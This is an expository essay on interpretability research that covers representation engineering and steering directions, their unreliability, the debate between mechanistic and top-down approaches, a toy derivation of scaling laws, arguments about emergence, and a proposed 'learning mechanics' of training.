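Suppose a layer has only two activations. On one topic, the honest prompt gives (5, 2) and the dishonest prompt gives (1, 1), so the difference is (4, 1). On another topic, they give (3, 6) and (−1, 7), so the difference is (4, −1). The average difference is (4, 0), so the honesty direction points along the first coordinate. A new text with activations (3.5, 9) looks honest, because its first coordinate is close to the honest average of 4 and far from the dishonest average of 0. Adding the honesty direction to another text's activations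 of (0, 5) gives (4, 5), which changes only the first coordinate.

Real layers have thousands of activations. Zou's team usually replaced the simple average with principal component analysis, a method that finds the line along which a set of points varies most. Typically, 5 to 128 examples were enough.

### What the directions could do

The honesty direction correctly classified over 90% of new examples in which the researchers had told the model to be honest or dishonest. A harder test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard version of this test counts the answer to which a model gives the highest probability. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, from 2023:

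| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading a truthfulness direction | 55.0 to 58.9 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| Steering with one fixed direction | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Steering with a direction recalculated for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning the model to shift its own activations | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The ranges come from three different sets of examples. The fixed direction helped only a little. Recalculating it for each input worked much better but took more than three times as much computation.

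Zou and colleagues' experiment shows that the activations contain information that helps to separate true answers from false ones, and the steering results show that changing the activations can change the answer. They conclude that the models had a consistent internal concept of truth and knowingly gave answers that conflicted with it. But neither result shows that a model believed one thing and said another. A model trained to predict text may give a misconception a high probability simply because people often write it.

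The team's checks show why reading and steering have to be tested separately. The researchers compared several ways to find a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier, gave the most accurate readings, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference between the activations for "love" and "hate" worked well for both reading and steering, but removing it didn't noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. Principal component analysis and simple averages did well on all three tests.

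Even a good direction can respond to the wrong thing. One that indicated immorality responded strongly to the words "use the gun" in a harmless answer, perhaps because the phrase often occurs in descriptions of wrongdoing. A few runs also went badly because the small sample of examples happened to share a superficial feature.

The paper also looks for relations between representations, which are closer to the higher-level rules that Hendrycks and Hiscott want. One such relation concerns risk. If an action has a 10% chance of causing 50 units of harm and is otherwise harmless, its risk is 0.1 × 50, or 5. The researchers found separate directions for probability, utility and risk. They had another model write five plausible consequences of each action, then calculated the risk from the readings for probability and utility. After they took logarithms, the calculated risk rose roughly in a straight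 line with the direct reading for risk, particularly in the earlier layers. They found this regularity without identifying any neurons, but a correlation can't show that the model computes risk by multiplying probabilities and harms.

### When steering fails

A single direction is a much coarser summary than a circuit, so the argument about edge cases applies to it too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues tested directions for a range of behaviours in two chat models. The effect varied widely between inputs, and on a significant share of them the direction had the opposite of the intended effect. This was partly because the models favoured certain answer labels, such as "A" over "B". The effect also weakened when the researchers added instructions that were not in the original examples.

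The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models. This suggests that success depends more on the concept and the examples than on the model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict it. They tested six newer models on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety, and measured how steeply each model's preference for the desired answer rose as they added more of a direction. They compared this slope with a signal-to-noise ratio that they could calculate before steering:

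SNR = (distance between the two averages)² / (variance of one group + variance of the other)

Here each group's variance is the total over all its activations. In the two-activation example, the averages are (4, 4) for honest prompts and (0, 4) for dishonest ones, so the distance is 4. The variances are 5 and 10, and the ratio is 16/15, or about 1.1. Doubling the distance with the same variances would raise the ratio to about 4.3.

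The correlation between this ratio and the slope was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in how well steering worked. Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. In these, the ratio closely tracked how well the averaging method recovered that direction, but was almost unrelated to how much the underlying features overlapped. Steering therefore seems to fail largely because researchers have found the wrong direction, although the evidence from real models is only a correlation. The tests also used only multiple-choice answers, so they can't show whether steering makes a model's ordinary writing worse.

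Researchers can check this ratio without knowing anything about circuits, which supports working from the top down. But even finding a direction that steers well doesn't show the steps by which it changes the answer, so the explanation is incomplete.

### Do mechanists have to start at the bottom?

Williams and colleagues don't think any one level is the only mechanistic one, so they reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism. A component of a neural network can be a single neuron or a direction that involves many neurons. A researcher who uses representation engineering to find a direction, and then works out what the network does with it, is therefore looking for a mechanism. This is a good answer to the claim that mechanistic research has to start with the smallest parts, but it doesn't address the argument about size, which applies to short explanations at any level.

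Vilas and colleagues think neuroscientists have exaggerated the promise of both approaches. People who work from the top down start with an operation they expect to find, and may misread their results if a different mechanism would also produce them. Working from the bottom up also requires assumptions, as the projects to map the brain's connections illustrate. Vilas and colleagues recommend doing both at once, so that findings at each level limit what researchers can propose at the others.

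They illustrate this with how models recall facts. When a model completes "The capital of France is", it might first raise the scores of words connected with France, such as "Paris" and "euro". It might separately raise the scores of words connected with capitals, such as "Paris" and "Berlin", then combine the scores and pick the highest. This proposal comes from thinking about the task, but researchers can use it to decide which parts to look for. Some weights should detect "France", and others should then raise the scores of the connected words. If no part of the network did this, researchers would have to revise the proposal.

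In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook reply more directly to the argument about size. They describe how Chris Olah and his colleagues found a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, yet a few sentences are enough to describe it. Early neurons respond to small patches of stripes, and later ones combine these responses into lines, then rough curves, and finally curves. One of the researchers used this description to set the weights of a new circuit by hand. The new circuit responded to images much as the original did, which is strong evidence that the description captures how the original works.

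Kästner and Crook want researchers to coordinate such methods, as biologists do. Researchers would divide an ability into smaller tasks, find the parts that perform them, test those parts in several ways, and try to rebuild the mechanism. They wouldn't have to inspect every parameter, because the same patterns often recur within a network.

Finding the parts can also help with edge cases. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name. This discovery explains the mistake and makes similar ones easy to predict. So a search for mechanisms doesn't always lose the exceptions, though Hendrycks and Hiscott fear it will.

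However, detecting curves is a simple visual task, so success there is weak evidence that the approach would work for tasks such as judging a legal argument. Kästner and Crook admit that their approach takes a lot of time and skilled work, and may be worth the effort only where mistakes would be serious.

### Deriving a law for the whole network

Scaling laws describe how a model's overall performance improves with its size or the amount of training data. Each tenfold increase typically reduces the avoidable part of the loss by about the same factor. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare these laws to Boyle's and Kepler's, which scientists found in measurements long before anyone derived them from a deeper theory.

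A simple model shows how a scaling law could arise. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, such as closing a bracket or naming a capital city, and that each token requires exactly one of them. We number the skills from the commonest to the rarest, and assume that skill k is needed with frequency

p(k) = C × k^−(a + 1)

where a is a positive number and C is chosen so that the frequencies add up to 1. A model with room for n skills learns the n commonest perfectly and none of the others. Each token that requires a missing skill adds one unit of loss, so the average loss is the total frequency of the missing skills. For large n, an integral gives a good approximation to this sum:

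L(n) = p(n + 1) + p(n + 2) + … ≈ C ∫ₙ^∞ x^−(a + 1) dx = (C/a) × n^−a

If a is 0.5, C is about 0.38, and ten times as many skills cut the loss by a factor of √10, or about 3.2:

| Skills learned | Tokens that require a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% |
| 100,000 | 0.24% |

The loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill all at once. Skill number 5,000 is missing from a model with 1,000 skills and fully learned in a model with 10,000. Only about one token in a million requires it, so learning it barely changes the average loss.

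The derivation assumes that skills are separate, that a network learns them in order of frequency, and that each takes up the same amount of capacity. Most importantly, it assumes that the frequencies follow a power law. If each skill were half as common as the one before it, the loss after n skills would be 2^−n, an exponential rather than a power law. The shape of the law therefore comes from the text, not from the network's wiring. The derivation divides the task into parts, but it doesn't identify the weights that carry out each skill.

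Measurements of real models agree with the conclusion, but this is only weak support for the assumptions, because other assumptions can also produce a power law. A better test would measure how often each skill is needed, use those frequencies to calculate a, and check whether the loss falls at the predicted rate and whether models learn the most common skills first. This is easiest with artificial tasks, where researchers can set the frequencies themselves, because ordinary text doesn't come with a list of skills. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws as one of the field's open problems.

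### When does an ability count as emergent?

In 2022, Jason Wei and his colleagues reported that some abilities of language models appear suddenly as the models grow, and called these abilities emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

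Some of these jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has four digits, an answer counts only if every digit is right, and mistakes in different digits are independent. A model that gets 32% of digits right will then get about 1% of sums right (0.32⁴). At 53% of digits it will get about 8% of sums right, and at 95% about 81%. The model's accuracy on digits could therefore improve gradually while its score on whole sums rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues found in 2023 that several of the reported jumps became smooth under more continuous measures, although other researchers doubt that all of them do.

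For Krakauer and his co-authors, even a real jump isn't enough. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent. They reserve the word for cases in which a system becomes organised in a way that allows a new, much simpler description. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. They look for at least some of these signs:

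- A new organisation appears as the system gets larger.
- The system changes abruptly, as in a phase transition, and needs a new description afterwards.
- The system forms a compressed internal summary and uses it.
- It finds a small set of basic patterns from which it can build many others.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different tasks.

They also think claims about language models need more evidence than claims about physical systems. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so complicated behaviour has to come from their interactions. Training adjusts each weight of a language model separately, using an enormous amount of human writing. Much of the complexity in the model's behaviour could come directly from that writing, as the power law did in the derivation above.

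Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it has formed a simpler internal description. One promising case is a Transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model uses it. Nanda's addition network looks like a clearer case, because its circles are a compact description that also works for sums not in its training data.

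This is awkward for Hendrycks and Hiscott, who treat emergence as a reason to pay less attention to a network's parts. If Krakauer and his co-authors are right, a model's behaviour alone cannot establish that an ability is emergent. Researchers have to find the higher-level variables inside the model and show that, given those variables, the details of the weights aren't needed to predict what the model will do.

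Krakauer and his co-authors also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". Calculators are better than people at arithmetic, but a mathematician can adapt an idea from one problem to many others. The researchers argue that language models have at best shown emergent capabilities. Their standard for intelligence is how efficiently a system solves problems, so high scores alone could not meet it, even on hard problems.

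Havlík (2025) takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that the abilities of language models are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. When a network learns to recognise cats, the ability belongs to the whole network and not to any one neuron or layer. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ affected the trained network as much as choosing all the initial weights again at random. He compares this to the weather, where tiny differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes even though the system follows exact rules.

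These facts support organisational emergence and explain why people can't predict in practice what a network will learn. The network's neurons and connections may still account for what it does, and such sensitivity doesn't rule out laws for whole networks. Two networks with different initial weights may end up with very different weights but nearly the same loss, much as two Januaries can have different storms but similar average temperatures.

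### A mechanics of learning

Simon and his co-authors hope to derive laws about whole networks from the process of training. They call the theory they have in mind "learning mechanics" and think that parts of it already exist. Its starting point is a rule for updating the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss)

The slope shows how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and η, the learning rate, controls the size of each step. Engineers know this rule exactly and can record every weight at every step. Simon and his co-authors attribute the difficulty to complexity, not a lack of information.

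A network with one weight, w, shows how a prediction can follow from the rule. If the loss is ½sw², where the sharpness s measures how steeply the loss curves, the slope is sw. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, a sharpness of 15 gives a multiplier of −0.5, and the weight shrinks towards its best value, zero. A sharpness of 25 gives a multiplier of −1.5, and the weight swings further from zero at every step. The boundary is at a sharpness of 2/η, which is 20 here. In large networks, sharpness often rises during training until it nears this boundary, then stays close to it. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Simon and his co-authors list it, along with scaling laws, among the simple empirical laws that a theory should explain.

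They also point to cases that mathematicians can solve exactly, such as networks without nonlinear functions, and to limits in which a layer has infinitely many neurons. As with Butterfield's infinite magnets, such a limit is useful only if large finite networks come close to it. Another part of the programme is the study of settings such as the learning rate, so that engineers can choose them on a small model and transfer them to a large one. The programme also includes a search for behaviour that recurs in very different networks, including similar internal representations.

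This programme aims to predict averages and other summary statistics, as statistical mechanics does for a gas. Unlike the one that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, it also requires those predictions to follow from the basic rules of training. If it succeeded, it would be much closer to a reduction in Nagel's sense than most research on circuits is. For now it is mainly a plan. Simon and his co-authors call current understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in the everyday work of training networks.

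Simon and his co-authors expect learning mechanics to support mechanistic interpretability, much as physics supports biology. The two fields would address different questions. A company could use a law about average loss to estimate how much better a larger model will predict text, but not whether the model will lie to its users. They also expect their theory to break down for many small or specially built networks. Researchers have found the most complete mechanisms in networks of these kinds.
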